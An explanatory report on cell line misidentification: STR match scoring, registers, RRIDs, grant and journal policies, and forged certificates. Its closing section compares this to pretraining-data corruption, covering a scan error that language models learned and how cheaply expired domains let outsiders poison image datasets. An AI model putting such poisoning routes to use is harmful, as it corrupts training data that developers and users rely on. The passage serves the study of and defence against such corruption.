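Profiles are only comparable if laboratories test the same sites. An American standard, ASN-0002, specifies them. A working group organised by ATCC wrote it, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published the first version in 2011, with eight sites. The 2021 revision raised the minimum to thirteen:

CSF1PO, D3S1358, D5S818, D7S820, D8S1179, D13S317, D16S539, D18S51, D21S11, FGA, TH01, TPOX and vWA.

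According to ANSI/ATCC's *Authentication Of Human Cell Lines* (2022), a further revision in 2022 made only editorial changes. Promega, which sells the test kits, lists the same thirteen sites for the 2022 version in its *Cell Line Authentication Guide*. ICLAC's *Match Criteria Worksheet* (updated August 2026) still uses the 2022 criteria.

Laboratories also test amelogenin, a gene that is six letters shorter on the X chromosome than on the Y. The 2011 standard included it in the match score, but the current one does not, because lines from men often lose the Y. In the study of 91 stored samples, 20 of the 46 from male donors had lost every male marker tested. The test can still reveal a Y in a supposedly female line, but a missing Y has misled researchers. For years they used a line called MDA-MB-435, which had two X chromosomes and no Y marker, as a model of breast cancer in women. It was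 actually M14, a melanoma line from a man, whose cells had lost much of the Y and duplicated the X.

### Three ways to score a match

Suppose a laboratory compares a query profile, from the culture it is testing, with a reference profile. Let q be the number of alleles in the query, r the number in the reference, and s the number they share. Capes-Davis, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Match criteria for human cell line authentication*, give three formulas:

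- Tanabe score = 2s / (q + r)
- Masters score against the query = s / q
- Masters score against the reference = s / r

The count covers only sites that gave a result in both profiles. A site with a single peak counts as one allele. Forensic scientists would count it as two, assuming that both parents passed on the same allele, but a cancer cell may have lost its other copy.

The scores differ in how they respond to lost and gained alleles. If a culture has lost some of the reference alleles and gained none, everything it still has is in the reference, so s = q and the Masters score against the query is 100% no matter how much has gone. If it has kept all the reference alleles and gained others, s = r and the Masters score against the reference is 100% no matter how many it has gained. The Tanabe score falls in both cases, though not by much at first. With e extra alleles and none lost, it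 is

2r / (2r + e)

which stays at 80% or more as long as e is no greater than r/2. The Masters score against the query is r / (r + e), which drops below 80% once e exceeds r/4. A culture can therefore contain twice as many foreign alleles before it fails on Tanabe as on the Masters query score.

According to the *Assay Guidance Manual*'s summary of the current standard, two samples that score 80% or more over at least thirteen sites probably came from the same donor. Samples that score below 70% are very unlikely to share a donor. If lines that should be related score from 70% to 79%, one may have changed a great deal in culture, or one may be a mixture.

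Other sources use different thresholds. ATCC's *Understanding the matching algorithm* says that only scores of 90% or more show a high probability of common origin, and that scores between 80% and 90% need further analysis. It recommends Tanabe for general use and Masters for identifying a contaminant. The study of the 91 stored samples also set its Tanabe threshold at 90%. A laboratory's report that a line is "authenticated" is hard to interpret unless the report gives the formula and the threshold.

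### Why 80% and not 100%?

Even a genuine culture may not match its reference perfectly. Cancer cells often gain or lose pieces of chromosome, and a lost piece may take an allele with it. At first only some cells in the flask lack the allele, and its peak shrinks. If a technician starts the next flask from a small number of cells, they may all lack the allele, and it disappears from the culture. Some lines also repair DNA copying errors poorly, so their alleles gain or lose repeats, usually one at a time. This is called microsatellite instability, and it makes the leukaemia lines Jurkat and CCRF-CEM vary considerably, even when they are handled carefully.

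A threshold has to tolerate these changes without accepting cells from another donor. To test whether 80% was suitable, Capes-Davis and colleagues gathered 2,279 profiles from four cell banks in the United States, Germany and Japan, all covering the original eight sites plus amelogenin. They sorted 1,157 of them into 369 sets, each from a single donor, and compared the members of each set with one reference profile. Only about half of the sets consisted entirely of identical profiles, but every member scored at least 80% in 362 of the 369 sets (98.1%) with the Masters query formula and in 364 with the Tanabe formula.

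To see how unrelated lines score, each of 223 well-established profiles was compared with all the others. After the pairs known to be related were removed, 49,224 comparisons remained. Of these, 49,184 scored below 50%, 36 scored in the fifties, four scored in the sixties, and none reached 70%.

The gap between the two groups is the main argument for the 80% threshold, and a good one. The 98% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers found related profiles partly by looking for ones that differed at no more than two sites, then checked their recorded history. They could have missed a renamed line whose profile had changed a lot. Most of the related lines that scored below the threshold were already known for unstable DNA, and in such lines a low score is weak evidence of a mix-up. Capes-Davis and colleagues recommend testing more sites or using another method for any score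 between 50% and 79%.

Adding sites makes an accidental match much less likely. Capes-Davis and colleagues cite a probability of about 1 in 88 million that two unrelated white Americans would have identical profiles at the original eight sites, and about 1 in 37 million for African Americans. Each additional site reduces the chance roughly tenfold, so going from eight to thirteen reduces it by a factor of about 100,000. These odds are for perfect matches. A rule that accepts 80% matches will accept more coincidental ones, and some researchers argued that eight sites were too few for such a rule. They recommended at least fifteen sites, and preferably a score above 90%. But a more detailed public profile also makes it easier to identify the donor by comparing it with other databases online.

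### A contaminated culture that passed

NorthGene received a sample labelled CHP-212, a line from a childhood nerve tumour. Ralston and Haskayne published the full profile, so readers can check every step.

One site failed in the laboratory. At the other sixteen, leaving out the sex marker, the sample had 38 alleles, including all 27 in the CHP-212 reference. The Tanabe score was therefore 2 × 27 / (38 + 27) = 54/65, or 83%, high enough for NorthGene to classify the sample as "related" to CHP-212.

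The two Masters scores measure missing and extra alleles separately, while the single figure combines them. Against the reference, the score was 27/27, or 100%, so the sample had every CHP-212 allele. Against the query, it was 27/38, or 71%, so more than a quarter of the sample's alleles were not in the CHP-212 profile. A laboratory that used the query formula with the same 80% threshold would not have passed the sample.

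The number of alleles at each site was also suspicious. A normal cell has at most two, and although a cancer line may have three at one or two sites, three at many sites suggests two people's DNA. Andrews, Lloyd and colleagues (2024), in *STRprofiler*, describe software that flags any profile with three or more alleles at three or more sites. The CHP-212 sample had this at eight of the sixteen. A few of the sites show the pattern:

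| Site | Sample | CHP-212 reference | NCI-H1299 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5S818 | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| D21S11 | 27, 29, 32.2 | 27, 29 | 32.2 |
| Penta E | 5, 11, 15 | 5, 15 | 11 |
| D2S1338 | 22, 23, 24, 25 | 22, 25 | 23, 24 |
| FGA | 20 | 20 | 20 |

NorthGene first checked that the extra peaks hadn't come from another sample in the same run or from a member of staff, and repeated the test on freshly extracted DNA. It then considered whether CHP-212 itself had changed. Published profiles of the line showed no variation, which made instability unlikely, but Ralston and Haskayne could not completely rule it out as the source of some of the peaks. They had reason to be cautious, because eight of the eleven extra alleles are exactly one repeat away from a CHP-212 allele, as microsatellite instability would produce. The other three are much further away. At Penta E, for example,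 an allele of 11 is four repeats from the nearest CHP-212 allele, 15.

The company's report came with a letter recommending mixture analysis, a search for the separate lines that could make up a mixed profile. The analyst went back to the raw data and added small peaks that the software had ignored and results from sites that had failed the usual quality checks. The analyst then searched Cellosaurus for lines that matched at 80% or more over at least thirteen sites, using the Masters score against the reference. The results included NCI-H1299, a lung cancer line, with a score of 100%.

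The choice of formula mattered here too. Over the same sixteen sites, NCI-H1299 has 21 alleles, and the enlarged sample profile has 39, including all 21. The Tanabe score is 42/60, or 70%, so a search with an 80% cut-off would have missed the contaminant. A Masters search against the reference would have found it, because the other line's alleles don't lower that score.

That same feature can produce false leads, since a profile with many alleles is more likely to contain those of an unrelated profile by chance. In this case there is better evidence than the 100%. NCI-H1299 accounts for all eleven extra alleles, including the three that instability could not easily explain. It also accounts for two details the analyst had recovered from the raw data. At TH01, the sample had a small peak for allele 9.3, which is present in NCI-H1299 but not in CHP-212. D19S433, the site that had originally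 failed, showed alleles 12, 14 and 15. CHP-212 has 12 and 15, and NCI-H1299 has 14.

Mixture analysis doesn't always identify the source of the extra alleles. NorthGene traced only a little over half of its inconclusive samples to another human line in Cellosaurus. Extra alleles may also come from a line nobody has profiled, from genetic instability, or from the person who collected the cells. Ralston and Haskayne recommend that people who work with cultures keep their own STR profile on record.

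To test for a mixture, a laboratory can also thaw the earliest frozen vial and see whether the extra alleles were already there, as the *Assay Guidance Manual* suggests. Or the laboratory can grow new cultures from single cells. If the original was a mixture, the new cultures will have different, simpler profiles. If each culture develops extra alleles again, the line is probably unstable.

### What a profile cannot show

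STR profiling can authenticate a cell line only if there is a reference profile to compare it with. Between 5.5% and 7% of NorthGene's samples had no public reference, so the company could give those customers only the sample's own profile. Some laboratories and companies keep their profiles private, and some suppliers have never made any. Souren and colleagues reported in 2022 that Cellosaurus listed more than 102,000 human lines and had profiles for just over 8,000 of them, or about 8%. A much smaller share of NorthGene's samples lacked a reference, presumably because laboratories mostly use well-known lines.

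A laboratory without a reference profile can still look for known contaminants. The *International Journal of Cancer* asks authors in this position to show that their line's profile is unique in a public database. A unique profile rules out HeLa and thousands of other lines, but it doesn't show that the cells came from the donor on the label, because a contaminant that had never been profiled would also look unique.

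A reference profile can be wrong if someone made it from a culture that had already been replaced. Every later sample of the false line will then match it perfectly. Cellosaurus attaches a warning to known cases, so a user has to read the line's entry as well as the match score. For example, the laboratory with the 91 stored samples searched for the closest relatives of a vial labelled CNE and got a 100% match to a line that Cellosaurus lists as contaminated.

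An STR profile also cannot detect a misclassified line, because all of a donor's tissues share the same profile. Biologists therefore sometimes test whether cells make proteins typical of the tissue on the label. But the proteins that cells make can change with how a laboratory grows them. ICLAC's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gives the example of Chang liver, which has been reported to make liver-specific markers even though it is HeLa. Protein tests can add information about cells whose donor is already known, but they are a poor substitute for a DNA profile.

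Because a DNA profile reflects the donor's DNA, two lines from one donor look alike, as would lines from identical twins. The profile also cannot distinguish a line from a genetically edited version of it, so it would not reveal a swap of the two flasks. Telling such lines apart requires examining mutations, gene activity or the number of copies of each gene.

Two vials of the same line can differ in ways that matter even when their DNA profiles match. The thirteen sites cover less than 0.0004% of the human genome. The *Assay Guidance Manual* describes a comparison of two vials of MCF-7, a breast cancer line, from the same batch at a commercial cell bank. The vials had identical profiles at eight sites and were only three rounds of subculture apart, but their cells behaved quite differently.

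STR profiling misses animal cells and bacteria in a human culture because human primers generally do not copy DNA from other species. Laboratories that also grow animal cells need a separate test. One option is PCR with primers for particular species, which misses any other species. Another is barcoding, which reads part of a mitochondrial gene that differs between species. Barcoding can identify a much wider range of animals, but it usually detects only the most abundant one in a mixture. Neither method can identify an individual. Mycoplasma needs its own test, and the bacterium is common enough that its DNA turned up in 7% of the sequences from the 1000 Genomes Project, a large public catalogue of human genetic variation.

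### Comparing donor, biopsy and culture

A database match links a culture to earlier samples of the same line, but it links the line to a person only if someone tested the donor. For a new line, ASN-0002 therefore recommends comparing the culture, the biopsy that started the line, and a sample taken directly from the donor. The pattern of matches helps show where a mistake happened.

| Result | Likely explanation |
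|---|---|
| All three match | The culture came from the donor |
| Biopsy and culture match, donor differs | The hospital attached the wrong person's name to the tissue |
| Donor and biopsy match, culture differs | Someone swapped the culture, or other cells overgrew it |
| Donor and culture match, biopsy differs | Someone mislabelled the stored piece of biopsy |

Small differences between profiles still need interpretation. A biopsy may contain healthy tissue as well as tumour, so its profile can include alleles that the tumour cells, and the line grown from them, have lost.

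The three-way comparison is most useful for primary cell lines, which laboratories have recently grown from tissue and which cannot divide indefinitely. They usually have no public reference profile, and an early mix-up leaves no genuine stock to go back to. NorthGene received 32 of them for testing in 2024 and 2025, and none had undergone the full comparison. For 28, the customer sent only the culture. The company compared the other four with the original biopsy and found that most did not match, though four samples are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even a match would not have shown that the biopsy came from the right patient, which matters if a study depends on the donor's ancestry or medical history.

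Some laboratories do part of this for new permanent lines. *KUSp, a novel oral spindle cell squamous cell carcinoma cell line* describes comparing the culture with the patient's original tumour and with a secondary tumour from a lymph node in the neck, then searching Cellosaurus. Using two separate tissue samples makes a single swapped sample easier to spot.

For most human lines established before 2000, nobody has made such a comparison, partly because laboratories didn't keep the tissue. The melanoma line M14 is an exception. Investigators could authenticate it in 2014 because some blood serum collected from the patient in 1975 had survived, along with a second line grown from his white blood cells.

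## Which remedies reduced the use of false cell lines?

A DNA profile reveals a false cell line only if someone orders the test, and authors have often kept using lines years after other biologists exposed them. Biologists have tried four main remedies: a public register of false lines, identifiers that lead authors to a warning, conditions on research grants, and checks by journals. The most detailed evidence comes from the *International Journal of Cancer*, whose staff check the paperwork for every human cell line in the manuscripts they consider. These checks kept many false lines out of the journal, but most of the manuscripts it rejected with serious cell line problems were published elsewhere.

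### A public register

Amanda Capes-Davis and Ian Freshney developed the first version of the register, which appeared in 2010. ICLAC, founded two years later, now curates it. ICLAC's *Did you notice the name change?* describes how the committee's volunteer members decide what to include. For each proposed entry, they review test data, such as an STR profile, and provenance information, such as where the tested sample came from. Provenance matters because a false sample from one laboratory may show only that this laboratory's stock is false. If the case isn't strong, for example because there is no STR profile to compare, the committee waits for more data. It keeps an internal list of lines that need more evidence, and members can vote on additions to the register.

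The fourteenth version of ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) lists 560 lines with no known authentic stock. A second table lists 48 lines that seemed to have no authentic stock until some was found. A researcher whose line is in the second table has to check where their own culture came from and test it. ICLAC knows that 84 of the register's 608 lines don't match the original donor or species, but doesn't know what those cells are.

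The committee's caution makes the register slow to change. Version 12 came out in January 2023 and version 13 in April 2024 (ICLAC, 2024). Version 14 followed nearly 22 months later, in February 2026, and added only 15 lines with no authentic stock, according to its release notes (ICLAC, 2026). Older entries can also change. The register used to list COLO 704 as the contaminant of COLO 720E, but COLO 704 turned out to be false itself, and the entry now lists COLO 684 or COLO 685. An old copy of the register can therefore be wrong as well as incomplete, and ICLAC advises researchers always to download it from the committee's website.

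Publishing evidence that a line is false has often failed to stop people using it. Horbach and Halffman, who estimated that 32,755 papers had used false lines, also followed three cases picked at random from the register. One was ALVA-31, a supposedly new prostate cancer line that biologists exposed in 2001 as PC-3. Of the 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the misidentification. The most recent appeared in 2016.

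Another case was JCA-1, also exposed in 2001, which researchers had taken for prostate cancer but which came from a bladder cancer. Only three of 18 later papers showed any awareness of the problem. Fourteen simply reported using JCA-1, and most of these described it as a prostate line. The third case was the family of supposed thymus lines, which came from a liver cancer. All 13 recent papers that used these cells presented the work as thymus research.

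Horbach and Halffman conclude that just listing a line as misidentified does not deter scientists from using it. Their counts don't quite test that claim, because they start when an article exposed each line, not when the register listed it. The last paper they found that used JCA-1 dates from 2009, before the register existed, so the JCA-1 case shows only that a journal article can go unread. The papers on ALVA-31 and the thymus lines are better evidence because they continued until 2016, by which time a public list had been available for six years.

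Exposing a false cell line sometimes reduces its use. Researchers used TSU-Pr1 less after a 2001 study showed that it was T-24, a bladder cancer line. Continued use is more typical. The line WISH supposedly comes from the amnion, the membrane around a fetus, but it is HeLa. Ralston and Haskayne report that researchers still publish studies of the amnion based on WISH cells, even though reputable suppliers clearly identify the cells as HeLa.

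### Identifiers that lead to a warning

A register of false cell lines helps only people who think to consult it. The Research Resource Identifier (RRID) also shows the warning to people who weren't looking for one, though it wasn't designed to do so. An RRID is a unique code for a research material, such as an antibody, a strain of mouse or a cell line. HeLa's is CVCL_0030. RRIDs are primarily used to remove ambiguity, since "H2" in a paper may mean a cell line, a gene, an antibody or part of a figure.

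An author finds the code by looking up the cell line on the RRID website or in Cellosaurus. Both sites display a warning if the line is on ICLAC's register. Cellosaurus also has warnings about some problems that the register does not cover, such as misclassified lines. It is also much larger, with 168,970 cell lines in its June 2026 release (Cellosaurus, 2026). Bandrowski (2022), in *A decade of GigaScience*, recalls that Cellosaurus joined the RRID system in 2016 at the request of editors at the journal *Cell* and an official at a US funding agency. They hoped this would make authors face the evidence about their cells before publishing.

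Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*. They used software to search the methods sections of almost two million open-access papers for cell line names, using the surrounding words to distinguish them from genes and reagents. The software found 305,161 cell lines in 150,459 papers. They compared these with a list of problematic lines from Cellosaurus and estimated that 8.6% were on it. They also collected 634 papers in which authors had supplied RRIDs for a total of 1,502 cell lines, of which 50 (3.3%) were on the list.

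Part of this gap could come from how the researchers matched names. An RRID identifies one line exactly, but a name in ordinary text may not. For the 8.6% estimate, they ignored hyphens and spaces, so "CF1" matched "CF-1". When Babic and colleagues accepted only exact matches, the share in the general literature fell to 5.1%. That is still significantly higher than the 3.3% in RRID papers, but the RRID rate is then about 35% lower instead of about 62% lower. Exact matching misses false lines with unusual spellings, and looser matching can count legitimate lines as false, so the true difference is uncertain.

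The gap doesn't seem to arise because papers with RRIDs appeared in better journals. The researchers looked at how often all papers in those journals, with or without RRIDs, named a problematic line. The weighted average was 17.1% of papers, slightly higher than the 16.1% across all journals.

The check doesn't account for differences between authors who publish in the same journal. An author careful enough to find the right code for every material may also buy cells from a cell bank, test them regularly and know about ICLAC's register. Such an author would use few false lines even if the website showed no warnings. Babic and colleagues didn't measure these habits, so they couldn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being careful. A journal could separate the two by requiring RRIDs from a random half of its authors, or by comparing the cell lines in each manuscript before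 and after the author looked up the codes.

Omitted codes could also make the RRID papers look cleaner than they are. An author who sees a warning has usually finished the experiments, and can then remove the data, explain the true identity of the cells, or leave out the code for that one line. Curators found cell lines in these papers that should have had an RRID but didn't. Babic and colleagues excluded them, which reduced the set from more than 2,000 cell line annotations to 1,554. If false lines were common among those without codes, the 3.3% rate is too low. Authors can also copy a code from someone else's paper and never see the warning, a possibility that Babic and colleagues consider important.

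Not every use of a listed line is a mistake. The researchers examined the 50 cases in the RRID papers and found that one was a typing error. Thirteen involved SH-SY5Y, which exists in both genuine and contaminated stocks, and 11 of those papers said that the cells came directly from a stock centre that holds the genuine line. Ten involved a brain tumour line that probably does come from a brain tumour, but not from the patient on record. Only about ten of the 50 needed a closer look to see whether the error affected the conclusions. Nobody has examined the roughly 26,000 listed lines in the general literature in the same way, so 8.6% is not the share of cell lines that researchers used wrongly.

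Bandrowski, also the senior author of the 2019 study, later said it showed that the use of problematic lines was 66% lower with RRIDs and that the identifiers dramatically reduce it. The published figures give 62% at most, and they show only an association. Bandrowski also co-founded and heads the company that runs the RRID website. The warning probably does some good, because it takes an author a few minutes and some authors will act on it, but we can't tell from the study how much.

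Most authors never reach the warning. By 2022, more than 1,000 journals requested or required RRIDs, according to Bandrowski, but only 6,848 papers had included one for a cell line. Babic and colleagues searched open-access literature only up to early 2018, and it already contained more than 20 times as many papers that named cell lines.

The same search suggests that the share of listed lines rose from 1997 to 2012 and fell from 2013 to 2018. The researchers chose 2012 as the dividing point because that year ICLAC started work and biologists published recommendations for authentication. The timing suggests the register may have helped, but the correlations were fairly weak, and several journals and funders changed their rules in the same years.

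### Conditions on grants

Funders can intervene before experiments begin. The most important rule comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. Since January 2016, applicants for most NIH research grants have had to attach a brief description of how they will ensure the identity and validity of their key materials, including cell lines, antibodies and speciality chemicals (NIH, 2015). Reviewers comment on the plan, and applicants must answer any questions about it before they receive the money.

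The NIH notice asks applicants only for the authentication methods they plan to use, although Souren and colleagues list NIH among the funders that ask for proof of authentication with the application. An applicant can therefore win a grant with a good plan and never send a sample to a laboratory. NIH expects grant holders to emphasise rigour in their progress reports, but the notice doesn't tell them to include authentication results.

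A weak plan doesn't lower an application's score either. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* reorganised the review of most research grants from January 2025 and relieved reviewers of several administrative questions, such as plans for sharing resources. Reviewers still assess the authentication plan but, as before, may not count it in the overall score. Ten years after the rule began, there appears to be no published evaluation of its effect on the use of false cell lines. Papers usually name the grants that funded them, so a researcher could compare how often false lines appear in papers from grants awarded before and after January 2016, with papers from other funders as a control.

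Some institutions go further than NIH. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas requires its researchers to authenticate their cell lines once a year. Souren and colleagues, who see the documents that authors send to the *International Journal of Cancer*, noticed that authentication is more common among researchers whose institution has its own testing facility. They give no figures, and an institution that builds such a facility may already have more careful staff. But an in-house laboratory makes the test easier to get and gives researchers someone to ask when a profile is hard to interpret.

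### Checks by journals

Journals have power over researchers that most registers and institutions lack, because nearly every scientist needs to publish. In 2007 the biologist Roland Nardone circulated a white paper proposing that authentication should be a condition for both grants and publication. In response, the editors of the *International Journal of Cancer* tried to form a consortium of leading journals and funders that would all require it. The organisations they approached declined, saying that authors and reviewers were responsible for avoiding false cell lines. In 2010 the journal began asking for proof of authentication on its own, and soon made it compulsory.

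Authors must now supply authentication documents no more than three years old for every permanent human cell line in the manuscript. The journal prefers an STR profile and asks for the original electropherogram, the graph of fluorescent peaks. It also accepts a recent invoice from a cell bank that tests its own stock. A trained member of the editorial team checks the documents before the manuscript is sent for review.

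The editors estimated that such checks added about 240 hours of administration over the first three years, not counting the time experts spent reading the profiles. Some authors objected that a colleague had given them the cells, or that they had already published several papers with them. Others declared that they had used no cell lines when they had. The editors had worried about driving away good papers, but manuscripts that came back with the right documents were accepted slightly more often than submissions in general.

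The policy also seems to have worked within the journal. From 2010 to the start of 2016, the journal published only two articles that named the false line HBL-100 in the title or abstract, and both had been submitted in 2009, before the rule. Over the same period, the number of such articles in other journals continued to grow.

Many other publishers have adopted rules since, though Souren and colleagues consider the policies of *Nature*, Cell Press and several others less strict than their own. In 2015, *Nature* and its associated journals announced a policy that asked authors to check their cell lines against a public list of more than 400 known false lines, as Rood describes in *Know Thy Cells*. More recently, Weiskirchen and colleagues set out an authentication requirement for the *Journal of Cell Communication and Signaling*.

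A rule that relies on authors' own statements may change their reporting more than their experiments. *Nature*'s publisher introduced a broader checklist on experimental methods in May 2013, and *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* compared 443 articles in its journals from before and after that date with 436 similar articles from other publishers. For randomisation, which means letting chance decide which animals get which treatment, authors could satisfy the checklist by explaining how they did it or by stating that they hadn't. Among the publisher's articles on experiments in living organisms, the share that described a method of randomisation rose from 1.8% to 11.2%, an increase that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among the remaining articles, the share that at least mentioned randomisation rose from 8.3% to 64.2%,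 compared with a rise from 5.1% to 9.5% in other publishers' journals.

The checklist therefore made authors far more open about their methods, but there was no clear evidence that many more of them were randomising. The study didn't measure whether anyone's cells were genuine, but reporting can differ from practice there too, because it is much easier to write that "all cell lines were authenticated" than to produce a matching DNA profile.

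### What one journal found when it looked

From July 2018 to June 2021, the *International Journal of Cancer* recorded every cell line problem in the manuscripts it considered for review. Souren and colleagues report on 747 manuscripts, which contained original data on 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% of the manuscripts arrived without valid documents, at least eight years after the journal started asking for them. Staff returned these manuscripts to the authors and eventually had valid documents for 3,091 of the 4,138 lines (74.7%).

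The staff identified 216 false lines, or 5.2% of the total. Of these, 186 had been completely replaced by other cells, 16 were mixtures of two lines, and 14 were hybrids formed when cells of two lines accidentally fused. Stomach cancer lines were the worst affected, at 25.4%, followed by liver cancer lines at 16%. The overall rate is a minimum, because the staff could check the 1,047 lines without valid documents only by looking for their names among known cases, which would not reveal a recent mix-up.

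Of the 216 false lines in the audit, 126 (58.3%) were known cases with no authentic stock, and an editor could have found them by looking up their names in Cellosaurus. The other 90 were not on the database's list of known false lines, and only the test documents revealed them. Some of the 126 may have entered Cellosaurus after the manuscript arrived, so a name search at the time could have missed more than 90.

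Accidents confined to one laboratory are an even stronger argument for testing, and they probably explain most of NorthGene's false samples. A register of cell lines could not list them, however fast the committee worked, because the line itself is genuine and only that laboratory's culture is false.

Testing also found problems that authors had missed in their own results. According to Souren and colleagues, authors often misinterpret STR profiles, so a certificate is of limited use unless a qualified person reads it. Even an expert depends on the reference data available at the time. The journal received a profile for SPC-A1, supposedly a lung cancer line. SPC-A1 had no public reference profile, and the submitted profile matched nothing in the databases. It passed because the journal requires only that a line without a reference have a unique profile. Two years later, the editors searched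 an updated version of Cellosaurus and found that the cells were MHCC97-H, a liver cancer line.

Yet researchers could have avoided many of these cases without any expertise. Six of the most frequent false lines in the audit were supposed stomach or liver lines from China that a 2015 study had shown to be HeLa or, in one case, a hybrid with HeLa. They account for 76 of the 216 cases, more than a third. By the time the audit began, anyone could have learned from a free website that these lines were false.

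The journal dealt with many of the errors without rejecting the manuscript. About 10% of manuscripts had a moderate problem, and the authors usually had to remove one false line or give it its true name. The editors rejected 35 manuscripts for severe cell line problems.

### Forged certificates and false suppliers

In six of those 35 manuscripts, the authentication documents were clearly fake. Some authors had put false allele labels on an electropherogram, and others had sent fabricated ATCC invoices for lines that ATCC doesn't distribute. Six out of 747 is a small share, but it includes only obvious forgeries.

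The journal also receives manuscripts from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. Souren and colleagues found that mandatory authentication helps to keep these manuscripts out, since a company that has done no experiments has no cells to test. The mills have adapted by inventing certificates or reusing parts of real ones, which is one reason the journal insists on original electropherograms. It also strongly advises authors not to publish these graphs, because paper mills could copy them, but this means readers cannot inspect the raw evidence. As a compromise, authors who create a new line can publish its repeat counts, which other laboratories need for comparison, without the graph.

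Several cell banks and companies in China were also selling false lines such as BGC-823 and SGC-7901, which are HeLa cells, sometimes with misleading authentication reports. The journal had accepted commercial invoices as proof because it assumed that a supplier with its own quality control would not sell false cells, and so it published papers based on some of these lines. It now accepts invoices from doubtful suppliers only with a valid certificate. Its editors have been correcting the published papers, which they describe as slow work.

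Few journals make such corrections. Ralston and Haskayne note that retractions for false cell lines are rare, and that authors more often acknowledge the error in a new article, which may not be clearly linked to the old one. Readers then keep citing the original. Horbach and Halffman argue against mass retraction because nearly all the errors were honest and some scientists have more than a hundred papers in the affected set. They suggest attaching a short notice to each paper with the name of the line the authors reported, the true identity of the cells and a reference to the evidence. Such notices would keep usable results in the literature and reach readers who never consult a register.

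### Where the rejected manuscripts went

Souren and colleagues then followed up 63 manuscripts with severe problems from July 2018 to December 2020. Thirty-nine came from the audit. The other 24 had never been considered for review, but staff had noticed that much of their data came from false lines. In every case the journal had told the authors clearly what was wrong.

Other journals published 50 of the 63 manuscripts, and 45 of those papers still contained the data from the false lines. In five cases, the authors had kept data from a known false line and given the line a different name. These five probably account for the difference between 45 and 50, in which case none of the 50 papers had dropped the false data. One manuscript with a renamed line came back to the *International Journal of Cancer*, which no longer considers submissions from authors it has caught doing this.

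For these 63 manuscripts, the rule changed where the work appeared but had little effect on its content. They were the worst cases, so the figures don't show how most authors react to bad news about their cells. Many authors with a smaller problem corrected it at the journal's request. It is also normal for a rejected manuscript to appear elsewhere, but the researchers in this group could no longer claim ignorance, the usual explanation for the use of false lines since Gartler's time.

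Papers in some fields still regularly use false cell lines. *Misspellings or “miscellings”*, a study co-authored by Capes-Davis, reports a manual check of 36 recent papers on miR-145, a small RNA molecule. The researchers found misidentified cell lines in about six of them (17%). They chose this topic because they had already found errors in its literature, so the rate will be lower in most other fields.

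The other journals could have stopped 32 of the 45 papers without asking for a DNA test. Those papers contained lines already known to have no authentic stock, which an editor could have found by looking up the names in Cellosaurus. For the other 13, a journal would probably have needed test results and someone able to interpret them. If more journals looked up the names, authors with known false lines would have fewer places to publish. Each journal currently has to discover the problem for itself, because data protection rules prevent the *International Journal of Cancer* from sharing the names of authors it has rejected.

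## How does corruption get into a pretraining corpus?

False cell lines mostly come from accidents. Accidents also corrupt training text, but outsiders can corrupt it deliberately without access to a developer's computers. They can take over a web address that a dataset already lists, edit a page shortly before someone copies it, or post text on other people's websites. A check that detects one of these may miss the others. The researchers who studied these routes don't compare them with cell culture, so the parallels below are only analogies.

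### A phrase from a bad scan

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for discussing research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched for the phrase and found several more papers that used it, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about scientific errors and misconduct. Magazinov suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

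A team at the Queensland University of Technology looked for the phrase in language models by giving them snippets of the original 1950s text and seeing how they continued it (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The team compared what was known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, the team could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

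GPT-3 completed text from the 1950s articles with the wrong words, so its training data very probably included the badly scanned version. It is less certain that this version came from Common Crawl, which is inferred from a list of sources. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is only weak evidence that the text was missing from GPT-2's training data, because GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger and could have memorised a rare phrase that GPT-2 was trained on but did not retain.

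The evidence is weakest for the step from models to new papers. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to translation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Most of the later papers also had authors from Iran, and Retraction Watch later reported the Farsi typo as a rival to the AI explanation. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. It became more common in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were writing with language models, but nobody has shown which papers got it from a model and which from a translation.

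The closest parallel in cell culture to the bad scan is a mix-up that happens while a laboratory is still establishing a line. Every later copy carries the error, and the records look correct. In the case of the scan, the article is genuine, the journal is respectable, and a hash computed after the scan would always match. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the text with an image of the printed page or scan the page again with different software, and it is hard to know which page to check. The printed page does at least still exist, whereas most misidentified cell lines have no authentic stock left.

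Once people know about an error, they can search for it. The Problematic Paper Screener automatically checks 130 million articles every week for suspicious phrases, including this one. But removing every training document that contains the phrase would also remove articles explaining the mistake. Human judgement is not always reliable either. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction.

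This accident came to light because the phrase is absurd. Someone planting a falsehood would choose words that read normally.

### Web addresses that change hands

Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses. A stranger can take over one of these addresses by registering its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues found that, for $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second.

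Older datasets were more exposed. PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, had 6.5% of its images on expired domains, compared with 0.3% for the largest dataset from 2022. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

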